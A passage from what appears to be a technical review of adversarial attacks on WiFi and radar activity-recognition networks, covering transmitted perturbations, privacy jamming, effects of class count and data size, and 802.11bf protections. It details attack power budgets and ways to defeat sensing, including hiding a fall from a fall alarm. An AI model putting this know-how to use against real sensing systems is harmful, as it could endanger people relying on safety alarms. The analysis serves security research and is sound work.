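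Li and colleagues sent 50 packets a second, so their attack caused the loss of about one extra packet per second. They argue that users wouldn't notice, which is plausible on their link because it lost one packet in seven without any attack, even though the radios were only two metres apart. The test doesn't show how much loss the attack would cause on a link that normally loses almost no packets.

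GRAW's link was much better, and its losses show that the useful range is narrow. Raising the perturbation by 1 dB, from −4 to −3 dB, increased the share of lost packets from 0.3% to 3.7%. At −3 dB, 8,000-bit packets averaged 4.8 wrong bits. The errors came in bursts; if they had been evenly spread, over 99% of packets would have contained at least one. Some packets had nearly half their bits wrong, which is what a receiver would get by guessing.

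These losses occurred while the two antennas carried separate streams of data. Kim and colleagues expect the link to remain reliable up to 2 dB if both antennas carry the same data and the receiver combines the two signals, though this would reduce speed. But they concede that strong perturbations noticeably degrade the link, and recommend using GRAW only when necessary.

Cao and colleagues don't report packet loss. They define stealth as avoiding a detector, but a simple detector worked well against their attack, WiIntruder. After they trained the sensing systems to recognise examples of its perturbations, average detection accuracy exceeded 97% in both rooms. A defender who had never seen the attack would not have those examples.

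### Changing the waveform to hide movement

Some receivers work like a radar but have no transmitter. They pick up another device's WiFi signals and compute a micro-Doppler spectrogram from the reflections. The attack by Loupa makes the transmitter add false Doppler shifts to its signal, so the spectrogram no longer shows how the person moved.

This attack was simulated, using software to generate WiFi frames and the reflections of model pedestrians and cyclists in an area of 20 by 40 metres. A convolutional network had to distinguish five kinds of scene: one pedestrian, one cyclist, two pedestrians, two cyclists, or one of each. The network was 88.5% accurate without the attack, and the paper reports that the attack can reduce accuracy to below 10%. Scenes with two cyclists remained the easiest to recognise.

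In one version, the false shift was always 100 Hz. At 5 GHz, someone walking at 1.3 metres per second causes a shift of at most about 43 Hz, so the false shift moved the walker's whole pattern to speeds no pedestrian reaches. Czerkawski and colleagues had found that radar networks are sensitive to shifts along the speed axis. The other version drew a new shift between 50 and 200 Hz for every frame, which smeared the spectrogram and worked better on nearly every kind of scene.

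Loupa gives no power budget. Its attack changes only the phase, so it needs no extra transmit power, but the perturbation is still large as measured by the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). Rotating a signal by an angle φ creates a perturbation with |e^{jφ} − 1|² = 2 − 2cos φ times the signal's power. If the angles are spread evenly over the circle, this averages 2, or a PSR of +3 dB.

The data should survive because the same phase change applies to the whole frame, so the receiver measures it along with the channel and corrects for it. This correction wouldn't work if only the training sequence were changed. Loupa doesn't test the data link itself and relies on an earlier paper for evidence on bit errors.

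### Perturbations as privacy protection

WiFi sensing works without a camera or people's consent, so a device in the home could monitor them without their knowledge. Kim and colleagues designed GRAW to counter such devices, and Loupa names protecting privacy as a second use of the micro-Doppler attack. In both cases, the household's own transmitter sends the attack to disrupt an unwanted recogniser.

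Protecting privacy has stricter requirements than sabotage, because a household wants to hide its activities all the time, while a saboteur may need to hide only one fall. At −4 dB, a 50% success ratio would reduce a recogniser's accuracy from 93% to about 46%, which is still well above guessing. Reducing it to the level of guessing takes more power and loses more packets. GRAW can't avoid this loss by switching on only when someone is spying, because the recogniser runs inside the other device and the router has no reliable way to detect it.

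GRAW would also disrupt sensing devices that the household wants to keep using. A perturbation that hides a fall from an intruder also hides it from a fall alarm that uses the router's signal. Kim and colleagues leave selective protection to future work. *IS WARS* describes an earlier scheme that attempted selective protection by aiming a directional reflector at places where an eavesdropper might hide, but the legitimate recogniser's accuracy still fell from 90% to 78%.

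Changes at the transmitter have a more basic weakness, which follows from the equation for the altered CSI. If an intruder's device has two antennas, with channels h₁ and h₂, the perturbation multiplies both by the same factor. Dividing one estimate by the other removes it:

$$\frac{\hat{h}_1}{\hat{h}_2} = \frac{h_1(1 + b/x)}{h_2(1 + b/x)} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

The ratio still changes when a person moves, so a recogniser could learn from it. Noise would limit the method where the perturbation nearly cancels the training sequence. The same division would remove Loupa's false Doppler shifts. Kim and colleagues tested GRAW against adversarial training and against a filter based on principal components, which weakened it considerably. They didn't test it against this ratio. An intruder could also listen to a neighbour's router, whose packets GRAW doesn't change.

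Households can't yet install GRAW on ordinary routers, because WiFi chips don't let outside software alter the training sequence. Kim and colleagues consider this restriction appropriate, since opening that part of the chip to other software would create new risks. They want manufacturers to build GRAW in instead. Li and colleagues assume that malicious firmware could make the same kind of change, but they tested their attack on software radios, not on a compromised router.

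### Whether physical constraints weaken attacks

The high success rates of some transmitted attacks are consistent with Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's finding that constraints weaken an attack. The 27.1% and 19.3% they report for the constrained attack are averages that include budgets as small as 40 dB. At the larger budget of 5 dB, the attack succeeded on between 39% and 59% of CSI-Bench recordings. GRAW achieved over 50% at 4 dB, which is in the same range, although the data and networks were different.

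Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, and they show that attacks are less effective when transmitted. The targeted attack by Li and colleagues succeeded almost every time on stored activity data and 90.47% of the time over the air. For user authentication, the rate fell from 98.63% to 83.83%. In tests on recorded CSI, GRAW needed up to 1.9 dB more perturbation than digital attacks for the same success rate. Both attackers controlled the WiFi transmitter, so they avoided the unknown channel and the timing errors.

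The loss was larger for WiIntruder, which uses a separate transmitter. Cao and colleagues switched off the part of their method that accounts for timing errors and report changes in accuracy of 58.1%, 34.8%, 39.5% and 60.4% for the four tasks. Their wording doesn't make clear whether these figures are the accuracy drops the attack still caused or the amounts by which those drops shrank. The attack weakened by 18 to 30 percentage points on the first reading and by 35 to 60 on the second.

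Li and colleagues also changed subcarriers one at a time over the air, which confirms that the benchmark is too strict in requiring neighbouring subcarriers to change together.

Attacks remain hardest when the attacker has a small budget and knows little about the target. Kim and colleagues adapted Li and colleagues' attack and tested it without access to the target network. The test used people out of the radios' line of sight, after training with a clear line of sight. The attack needed more than 5 dB PSR to reduce accuracy to chance, over 30 dB above the nominal limit in Li and colleagues' study. None of the four WiFi studies shows a separate transmitter fooling an unknown recogniser at a measured budget of −20 dB or less.

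## Effect of data-set size and number of classes

The data sets in the attack studies range from a few hundred recordings to tens of thousands, and from 4 classes to 276. In theory, more classes should make a classifier easier to fool, and more training data should make it possible to train a robust one. The WiFi and radar results don't clearly follow either pattern.

### Why extra classes help an untargeted attacker

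For a linear classifier, as in the DeepFool example, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is the shortest of the distances to the rival classes:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{s_y(x) - s_k(x)}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}$$

Here y is the current label of x, and s_k and w_k are the score and weights of class k. Adding a class while the other scores stay fixed can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. In the invented three-activity example, the boundary with "sit" was 1.0 away and the boundary with "walk" was 0.4 away. A classifier with only the classes "fall" and "sit" would resist any perturbation weaker than 14 dB. Adding "walk" lets the attacker succeed at 22 dB, with about a sixth of the power.

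If a neural network's existing scores stay fixed, adding an activity can only shrink the region where "fall" has the highest score, so it cannot make an attack on that class harder. But developers normally retrain the network when they add an activity, which moves every boundary. The new network might separate falling from walking by a wider margin, which could make the attack harder.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of reaching each rival class within the budget, independently of the others. With K classes, the untargeted success rate is then 1 − 0.95^(K−1). Real boundaries are not independent, because a recording that the network barely recognises is probably close to several of them. With 14 classes, the rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the same recordings are vulnerable for every rival class, to 65%, if no recording is vulnerable for more than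 one.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive a limit that also covers retrained networks. They assume that hidden factors with a normal distribution generate the data, as the speed and size of a movement might generate a recording. If K classes are equally common, the share of inputs that change label when the factors move by a distance of at most r is at least

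$$1 - K\left[1 - \Phi(a + r)\right], \qquad a = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this minimum for r = 1, which is one standard deviation of a single factor.

| Classes | Accuracy from guessing | Success if each rival has a 5% chance | Minimum share vulnerable at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 68% |
| 5 | 20% | 19% | 84% |
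| 6 | 17% | 23% | 85% |
| 14 | 7% | 49% | 90% |
| 276 | 0.4% | almost 100% | 97% |

In both calculations, attacks become easier as the number of classes, K, grows, but going from five classes to six makes little difference. Fawzi and colleagues also note that some earlier theoretical bounds implied the opposite. Getting a decibel figure from their own bound requires knowing how strongly the hidden factors affect the signal, which nobody knows exactly for a moving body in a room.

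Extra classes don't help a targeted attacker in the same way. In the 5% illustration, the chance of reaching one chosen label is 5% whether there are five labels or 276.

The number of classes also changes what an accuracy figure means. An attack that made predictions random would have an untargeted success rate of 80% with five equally common classes and 99.6% with 276. After three-step PGD, the SignFi network of Yin and colleagues was still about 10% accurate, which is 29 times the accuracy of guessing among 276 signs but would be worse than guessing among six activities.

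### Image networks with different numbers of labels

Experiments on images show that the effect persists after retraining. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine networks on handwritten digits, starting with only 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time. The more digits a network had to distinguish, the less accurate it was under FGSM. The trend was similar when they fixed the training set at 10,000 images, although the number of images per digit then fell from 5,000 to 1,000 as digits were added. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, also found that robustness fell as they added classes.

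Li, Fan and colleagues always added the digits in the same order, so part of the trend could come from which digits were added. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) avoids this by using images of every class each time and changing only the number of labels the network learns. The simplest network learned two labels, "class 1" and "other", and the more complex ones split "other" into more labels. An attack counted as a success only if it moved an image into or out of class 1, so confusion among the other classes didn't matter.

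Networks with more classes were still easier to fool. Cutting the number of classes from ten to six made little difference, but cutting it to four or two made the network much more robust. If the same holds for radio data, a fall alarm would be safer from attack using a network that learns only "fall" and "other" than using one that learns six activities when the alarm needs only one.

### Why a robust classifier can need more data

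*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to classify clean data. Its model has two equally common classes. Examples from one class are a list θ of d numbers plus normally distributed noise, and examples from the other are −θ plus noise. The Euclidean norm of θ is √d, so its values are around 1 in size. The noise has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4), so any single number is weak evidence of the class.

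Suppose d is 10,000, every value of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A simple learner uses one labelled example as its weights. In the weighted sum for a new example, the noise mostly cancels and the contributions from θ add up. The score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the learner misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand examples.

The learner's weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker who moves every input number by 0.25 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by about 10,200, which fools the learner on around half of the examples. This perturbation is 26 dB below the input. If the learner instead averages 100 labelled examples, its weights are much closer to θ and their average size falls to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only 2,500, which is almost never enough to fool the learner.

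A cleverer learner can't escape the problem. Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples n needed to resist changes of up to ε per number satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \leq \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \leq c'$$

for some constants c and c′. One example is enough for clean accuracy, so at a fixed ε the extra cost of robustness grows roughly with √d. The proof works because n examples give only a rough estimate of θ. If every value of that estimate is below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from one class and add it to the other. Nobody who has seen only those n examples can then tell the classes apart.

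The input size d is 85,500 numbers for NTU-Fi and 14,000 for CSI-Bench, so √d is 292 and 118. These values can't be read as numbers of recordings, because the theorem's constants are unknown and WiFi data don't follow its model. The theorem also limits the attack by its max norm, not by a decibel budget.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. When every input is either +1 or −1, rounding to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for a robust classifier. Radar voxels that count detected points are somewhat similar, because rounding to whole numbers would remove small digital changes. WiFi amplitudes vary continuously, so rounding them would also remove real information.

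Schmidt and colleagues found the same need for data in adversarially trained image networks. With over 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, accuracy on clean images stopped improving with more data long before accuracy under attack did. On a smaller set of photographs, much of the resistance the network learned in training did not carry over to new images. Accuracy under attack was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images.

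### More data without adversarial training

The theorem concerns the best robustness a developer could achieve, while most of the attacked WiFi and radar networks had only ordinary training. For such networks, more data can at first reduce robustness. Sun and colleagues trained image networks on increasingly large subsets of the same data, then added artificial images. Clean accuracy rose, but robustness fell at first and rose only once the training set was large enough. This turning point came earliest for handwritten digits and latest for photographs of objects. Sun and colleagues suggest that additional data initially make the decision boundary more intricate, so more points lie close to it.

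The later rise in robustness may partly reflect weaker attacks. With more data, the networks' probabilities moved so close to 0 or 1 that the gradients almost vanished, which can make FGSM and PGD miss perturbations that would fool the networks. Sun and colleagues argue that the robustness was real. But robustness against Carlini-Wagner, which can use the networks' raw scores instead of their probabilities, started to rise later than robustness against the other attacks.

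More data doesn't always help adversarially trained networks catch up with ordinary ones. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for two simple models, extra data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training. According to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), a robust model's accuracy on clean data can rise or fall as the training set grows.

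However, not all of the data need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into two parts. One depends on whether the model's prediction is correct, and the other only on whether the prediction stays the same under perturbation, which a developer can measure without labels. This is promising for WiFi because a router can record CSI all day, but labelling it takes a person's time. SecureSense's penalty for inconsistent predictions doesn't use labels, so a developer could apply it to unlabelled recordings.

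### The radio studies side by side

The table lists white-box results from the radio studies in order of number of classes. For NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench, it gives the range of success rates for the unconstrained attack that is consistent with the published averages.

| Data and study | Samples | Classes | Numbers per input | Aim | Perturbation SNR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler sensor, Yang, Zhao and Yan | 39,690 windows from 42 trials | 4 | 256 | Untargeted | 9–28 dB | 58% |
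| CSI-Bench activities, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | 22,636 | 5 | 14,000 | Untargeted | 20 dB | 75–95% |
| CSI-Bench identities, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | 11,485 | 5 | 14,000 | Targeted | 20 dB | 0–0.4% |
| NTU-Fi activities, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | 1,200 | 6 | 85,500 | Untargeted | 20 dB | 35–69% |
| Radar activities, Czerkawski and colleagues | 1,752 | 6 | 32,768 | Untargeted | 20 dB if the mean square is 1 | 100% |
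| Radar gestures, Ozbulak and colleagues | 2,347 | 6 | 504,000 | Targeted | 49–57 dB (median) | 100% |
| Widar gestures, Yin and colleagues | 360 or 2,160 | 6 | 18,000 or 36,000 | Targeted | 31.7 dB | 94% |
| NTU-Fi identities, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | 840 | 14 | 85,500 | Targeted | 20 dB | 0–2% |
| SignFi signs, Yin and colleagues | 2,760 or 5,520 | 276 | 18,000 or 36,000 | Untargeted | 33 dB | 91% |

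The figures for the Doppler sensor and the radar activities are error rates, so they include inputs that the network mislabelled before the attack.

SignFi has by far the most classes, and a small perturbation easily fooled its network. But the Widar network has only six classes, and a targeted attack on it succeeded 94% of the time with almost the same perturbation budget. NTU-Fi also has six classes, yet an untargeted attack, which is easier, succeeded less often on it even with about 15 times the power. Other differences between the studies matter more here than the number of classes.

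The best comparison is between NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench, because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used the same attack algorithm, budgets and five network designs for both. CSI-Bench has about 19 times as many activity recordings and one class fewer. The average success rate of unconstrained attacks was 22 points higher on CSI-Bench, although one might expect more data and fewer classes to make networks harder to fool. For constrained attacks, it was 8 points lower.

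The order also reverses for identifying people. CSI-Bench has 14 times as many recordings for this task as NTU-Fi, and targeted attacks succeeded less often on it at every budget. At 10 dB, the success rate was 1.4% on CSI-Bench and 11.4% on NTU-Fi, averaged over constrained and unconstrained attacks.

Comparing adversarially trained networks tests the theorem more closely, because these networks were trained to be robust. Under a 10 dB attack, the adversarially trained activity networks averaged 36.3% accuracy on NTU-Fi and 9.0% on CSI-Bench, so accuracy was again lower on the larger data set. However, the networks had trained against perturbations with only a tenth of the attack's power.

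The failure of PGD training on SignFi at 23 dB fits the theory better, because SignFi has few recordings of each sign. But SignFi also has 46 times as many classes as NTU-Fi, so the number of classes could equally be the cause.

### What else differs between NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench

| | NTU-Fi activities | CSI-Bench activities |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | One router model | Many kinds of commercial device |
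| Places | Laboratory | Five everyday environments |
| People | 20 | 6 |
| Smoothing over time | Yes | Not reported |
| Input | 3 antenna pairs × 114 subcarriers × 250 steps | 1 × 56 × 250 |
| Average clean F1 | 97.0% | 87.0% |

Any of these could outweigh the effect of size. The lower clean score suggests that many CSI-Bench recordings lie close to a decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to change the predicted class.

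Sample counts also don't measure how varied the data are. The theorem assumes independent examples, but two recordings of the same person in the same room have a lot in common. NTU-Fi has fewer recordings than CSI-Bench but more than three times as many people.

The constraints may be stricter on CSI-Bench than on NTU-Fi. CSI-Bench's five-second samples have 250 time steps, or 20 milliseconds per step, compared with 2 to 4 milliseconds on NTU-Fi. If the software smoothed perturbations over the same number of steps on both data sets, it removed much slower changes from the CSI-Bench attacks than from the NTU-Fi attacks. That could explain why the constraints reversed the order.

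The choice of network had a larger effect than the choice of data. On NTU-Fi activities, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against the MLP and 60.6% against TimeSformer, a network that applies attention to time and space separately. On CSI-Bench, the success rate rose to 29.0% against the MLP and fell to 45.2% against TimeSformer. The average across all five networks was 7 percentage points higher on CSI-Bench than on NTU-Fi, but less than 3 points higher without the MLP.

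### How data leakage inflates clean accuracy

Data leakage means that information from the test set reaches the network during training. In WiFi sensing, it often happens because researchers split recordings at random, so the same people appear in both the training and test sets. The network can then score well by learning how each person moves, even if it would fail on a stranger.

Varga (2024), in *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition*, rebuilt a published system that converts CSI to images and had a reported precision of 99.9%, then trained it on two public data sets. The results were only slightly below the published figure when the data split ignored who was in each recording, but performance dropped noticeably when each person's data stayed in one part of the split.

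A random split of NTU-Fi would leak in the same way. If its 1,200 recordings are spread evenly over 20 people and six activities, there are ten of each person doing each activity. With 70% of the data used for training, the training set would contain about six recordings of the same person doing the same activity as any given test recording. The chance of it containing none is about 1 in 50,000. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained on 70% of the data and don't mention separating people between the training and test sets.

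In a small data set, reserving people for testing leaves few for training, and a test on one or two people gives an unreliable estimate. Having many recordings doesn't help if they come from few people, as in CSI-Bench's activity recordings.

Leakage also distorts estimates of the damage from an attack. A recogniser whose accuracy drops from 98% to 30% under attack seems to lose 68 points to the attacker. If its accuracy on new people were only 55%, it would lose 43 of those points without any attack. The attack's measured success rate could also be too low, because a network tends to be more confident about recordings that resemble its training data, so an attacker may need a stronger perturbation to change their labels.

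### An experiment that could separate the effects

Neither Gopalakrishnan and Hailes nor Yin and colleagues varied the size of the training set or the target's number of classes within one data set. Yin and colleagues varied the number of classes only in the attacker's substitute network.

SignFi would suit a test of the effect of the number of classes, because one person made all 276 signs in the same laboratory with the same equipment. Researchers could draw random sets of 14, 28, 56 and 112 signs and train a network on each. In one series, every sign would have 16 training recordings. A second series would keep the total at 224 recordings by reducing the number per sign from 16 to 8, 4 and 2 as the sets grow. A trend that appeared in both series would be hard to attribute to the amount of data. Repeating the random draws would show how much the results depend on which signs are in the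 set.

CSI-Bench has enough recordings to test the effect of data-set size. Researchers could train on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 recordings from the same five people, test on a sixth, and repeat this with each of the six left out in turn. A second series would fix the number of recordings at 3,000 but take them from one, three or five people, to separate the effect of more recordings from that of more people. Both series would need ordinary and adversarial training, since the theory predicts different results for each.

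The most useful measurement would be the median size, in decibels, of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct label, found by a strong attack with many steps and random starts. For the class experiment, researchers should also measure the smallest perturbation that turns one particular sign into another. If extra classes only give the attacker more labels to aim for, the perturbation needed to cause any error should shrink as classes are added, while the one needed to produce the particular sign should stay about the same. If both shrink, retraining with more classes has also moved the existing decision boundaries closer to the recordings.

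## Why WiFi and radar classifiers are exposed

An attack on a live system needs a network that reacts strongly to a small computed change and a way to get that change into the data. Networks for photographs and for radio data both have this weakness to small changes. How an attacker can add the change depends on how the radio receiver works, which differs between WiFi and radar.

### Computed perturbations and random noise

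Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument can be restated for a budget that limits power. Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two activities with the score w·x, which has one weight for each of d input numbers. A perturbation δ of length e changes the score by w·δ. The change is largest when δ points along w:

$$|\Delta s_{\text{computed}}| = e\,\|w\|_2$$

Random noise of the same length changes each input by about e/√d with a random sign, which gives a typical shift of

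$$|\Delta s_{\text{noise}}| \approx \frac{e}{\sqrt{d}}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{e\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Noise needs √d times the length of the computed perturbation, or d times its power, to move the score as far. This gap is 10 log₁₀ d decibels, which is 49 dB for an NTU-Fi input of 85,500 numbers and 41 dB for a CSI-Bench input of 14,000. The gap is the same for every linear classifier with a given input size because the weights cancel out. Even at that power, noise is as likely to help the correct class as to hurt it, and it moves the score the full distance in the harmful direction only 16% of the time.

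A classifier can therefore handle noise well and still be easy to attack. Suppose the correct class leads by three times the typical shift that receiver noise causes. Noise then changes about one label in 740. An attacker can close the same lead with a perturbation 3/√d times as long as the noise. For NTU-Fi, that is 1% of the noise's length, or 40 dB below the noise.

But a large input does not by itself make a classifier fragile. If the software repeated every input number four times and divided the weights by four, the scores would stay the same. The smallest perturbation that changes the label would also stay at the same decibel level. The gap between that level and the noise the classifier tolerates would grow by 6 dB, but only because noise would average out better over the repeated numbers. Input size didn't determine the results in the benchmark by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes either.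 Unconstrained attacks on activity recognition succeeded more often on CSI-Bench, which has the smaller inputs, while unconstrained attacks on identification succeeded more often on NTU-Fi.

### Why the measured gap is smaller

The SecureSense experiments give a rough measurement of the gap for a real network. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 damaged the undefended activity network as much as an FGSM step between 0.05 and 0.10 would have. The noise had 26 to 32 dB more power than such a step, a gap about 20 dB smaller than the linear model predicts.

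Part of the difference comes from the network's curvature, which reduces a computed perturbation's advantage as the perturbation grows. Very strong noise also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the network can fail on those for reasons unrelated to any one direction. With six activities, noise can also cross any of five boundaries.

Smoothing filters also reduce the gap. The factor d applies only if the noise in each input number is independent of the rest. Averaging the recording over time makes the noise in neighbouring values vary together, which leaves fewer independent directions. If the noise varies together across each group of ten neighbouring time steps, an NTU-Fi input effectively has 8,550 independent numbers, and the gap at the network's input falls to 39 dB. If it also varies together across each group of ten neighbouring subcarriers, the gap falls to 29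 dB.

The filter removes much of a perturbation that alternates rapidly between packets, so it weakens attacks that don't account for it. An attacker who knows the filter can include it in the gradient computation and find a perturbation that passes through. A slow natural disturbance, such as a second person crossing the room, also passes through and can harm classification more than white noise of equal power.

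### An open medium and a weak echo

An antenna adds up every signal that reaches it in its frequency band. Han and colleagues warn that radio waves pass through obstacles, so someone could monitor a home with a sensor hidden behind a wall. For the same reason, an attacker's transmitter could reach a receiver from the next flat. WiFi also uses bands where anyone may transmit without a licence, so a receiver can't treat an unfamiliar signal as a sign of an attack.

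The signal the attacker has to compete with is weak. In free space, the standard radar equation gives the power of a person's echo relative to the direct WiFi signal as

$$\frac{P_{\text{echo}}}{P_{\text{direct}}} = \frac{A D^2}{4\pi r_1^2 r_2^2}$$

where D is the distance between the two WiFi devices, r₁ and r₂ are the person's distances from each, and A is the person's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the body reflects. Take two devices four metres apart, a person standing two metres to one side of the midpoint, and a cross-section of one square metre. The echo then has 2% of the direct signal's power (−17 dB), and it can raise or lower the received amplitude by at most 14%. A network that recognises activities from WiFi amplitudes has to work with changes of about this size.

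The echo spreads out twice, on its way to the person and again on its way to the receiver, while an attacker's signal spreads out only once. In this example, an attacker ten metres from the receiver could match the echo's power with about 12% of the WiFi transmitter's power. A perturbation 20 dB below the echo would need only 0.12%. Walls would raise these figures, and a signal that matches the echo's power doesn't necessarily have the right pattern to fool the classifier.

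A radar has the same disadvantage, and it grows quickly as the person moves away from the radar. If the person is three metres from the radar and the attacker is ten metres from it with a similar antenna, the attacker needs about 10% of the radar's power to match the echo. If the person is five metres away, the attacker needs only 1.3%.

People are also unlikely to notice the altered data. An attacker who changes a photograph may have to hide the change from anyone who looks at it, but people in a room can't interpret raw WiFi amplitudes. In practice, automatic detectors and damage to the data link limit the perturbation. A resident might notice a wrong output, such as a light switching on in an empty room. A missing fall alarm is harder to notice, because a carer elsewhere sees the same thing as on a day without a fall.

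### Public training sequences and private chirps

The WiFi standard publishes the training sequence because every receiver needs to know it. Encryption protects the data that follow. A valid cryptographic check shows that the data came from the right router unchanged, but not that the channel estimate is free of interference. An attacker who adds a signal during the training sequence can change the CSI without altering any protected bits, provided the receiver can still decode the packet.

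A secret training sequence would make a precise attack harder, because the attacker couldn't fit a perturbation to a sequence they didn't know. It wouldn't stop random interference or a moving reflector, because neither requires the attacker to know the sequence.

Sensing that reuses communication packets depends on signals that many devices can produce. A radar normally transmits and receives in the same device, so no other device needs to process its chirps. It mixes whatever arrives with its own outgoing chirp and filters out all but the low frequencies. If the chirp rises by 100 MHz per microsecond and the filter passes frequencies up to 10 MHz, an attacker's chirp with the same slope must arrive within 0.1 microseconds of the radar's own, or the filter removes it. A chirp with a different slope crosses the filter's range only briefly and adds a burst of noise.

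A radar designer can make this harder still by varying the timing or slope of the chirps unpredictably. WiFi devices can't vary their training sequences this way unless both ends agree on the changes.

A radar that knows its own waveform can still be fooled by objects that reflect it. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* describes two such attacks. MetaWave uses tags that absorb radar waves, reflect them or change their polarisation, and TileMask uses passive reflections to hide objects from a neural network. Research on these fixed tags has concentrated on car radars. A fixed tag can't follow a person's movements, so an attacker would probably need a reflector that changes over time to imitate an activity.

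### What IEEE 802.11bf standardises

Researchers had sensed people with WiFi for over a decade before the standard explicitly supported it through the amendment 802.11bf, published on 26 September 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The amendment covers licence-exempt bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz, and lists presence detection, motion detection and gesture classification as possible applications. It standardises how devices request, make and report measurements, and leaves the classifier to the manufacturer.

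In the procedure for ordinary WiFi bands, one device requests that another take part and proposes settings such as the bandwidth. When an access point leads the measurement, it can first poll the other devices to see which are available. It then announces the measurement and sends a sounding packet, which contains training fields but no user data. The receiving devices estimate the CSI and send back a report if the access point requested one. A phone or sensor can also request that the access point run measurements on its behalf, which the amendment calls sensing by proxy.

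Sounding packets could make some attacks easier to hide because they carry no user data to damage, whereas the transmitted WiFi attacks in the previous sections had to avoid damaging the data link. The announcement before each sounding packet also helps an attacker with a separate transmitter time the attack, because the gap between the two is short and fixed.

The amendment defines protected versions of the requests, responses and reports that accompany a measurement. An access point can require devices that haven't joined its network to set up encryption keys before they take part, and must then discard requests from any without keys. One version of this policy setting exempts measurements with a bandwidth of 20 MHz.

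| Attack | Would protected messages stop it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider forges a measurement report | Yes |
| A device without keys requests a measurement | Yes, if the access point requires keys |
| A hacked device on the network falsifies its own report | No |
| Someone transmits during the sounding packet | No |

The announcement for WiFi ranging, which measures the distance between devices, can include a sequence authentication code. The amendment marks this code as not applicable to sensing announcements.

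Another amendment, 802.11bi, is meant to strengthen privacy, and the IEEE 802.11 Working Group gives its publication date as 23 October 2026. Privacy protection such as hiding a device's identity doesn't prove that a channel measurement is genuine.

It is unclear how widely people use WiFi sensing in 2026. *New IEEE Wi-Fi Sensing Standard Paves Way for Routers That Detect Movement* reports that industry analysts expected the first commercial products to reach British homes and businesses during 2026, but neither this forecast nor the publication of a standard shows how many systems are in use. The type of use also matters, since a wrong label does more harm in a fall alarm than in a light switch. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes expect that large sites may need dozens of sensing devices, which would give attackers more places to break in.

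### Changing the label instead

An obvious objection to white-box digital attacks is that malware that can rewrite the network's input can probably rewrite its output too, changing "fall" to "sit down" directly. This would work every time, without gradients or a power budget.

The computing time strengthens the objection. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that their LeNet would take 446 milliseconds to classify one NTU-Fi recording on a small device. Their white-box attack computes 500 gradients per recording, which would take that device 3.7 minutes even if each gradient took no longer than a classification. For their MLP, which needs only 1.12 milliseconds per classification, the same calculation gives about 0.6 seconds. Changing the label would take almost no time with either network.

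Malware with full control of the device can change every label, however robust the network is. The upper bound that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes claim for digital attacks is therefore no use to a defender facing such malware. The measured success rates describe the network's sensitivity rather than the harm the malware could do.

The bound is more useful for a transmitter, but it holds only for perturbations within the budget. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes point out that multiplying the CSI x by a factor α is the same as adding (α − 1)x, so their additive attack also covers changes to the training sequence. But a transmitter that tripled the amplitude of every subcarrier would add a perturbation with twice the signal's amplitude, which is 11 dB stronger than anything in their tests.

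A better reason to study white-box attacks is that an attacker can learn the network's weights without access to the victim's device. If a manufacturer installs the same network in every unit, an attacker can buy a unit, extract the weights and compute a universal perturbation. The attacker would then have to transmit the pattern, since changing the label directly would require breaking into the victim's device. In the revised benchmark, universal perturbations at 10 dB succeeded on 59.1% of NTU-Fi activity recordings and 72.3% of CSI-Bench ones. With constraints meant to imitate a radio channel, the rates fell to 30.3% and 20.5%. These were digital tests, so they don't show how often a transmitted pattern would work.

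The objection is also weaker when the attacker controls only part of the system. Under 802.11bf, one device can measure the CSI and report it to another that runs the classifier. A hacked smart plug could falsify its measurements but couldn't change the label. Altered measurements are also harder to detect afterwards. If someone reruns a stored recording through the classifier, a label that malware changed won't match the new result, but a perturbed recording will produce the same wrong label again.

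An attacker who controls the smart plug may not have the neural network, and would then need a transfer attack. In the revised benchmark, unconstrained transfer attacks succeeded on only 8.8% of NTU-Fi activity recordings and 14.4% of CSI-Bench ones, averaged over the four budgets. Even at 5 dB, the success rates averaged over constrained and unconstrained attacks were only 14.5% on NTU-Fi and 22.1% on CSI-Bench.
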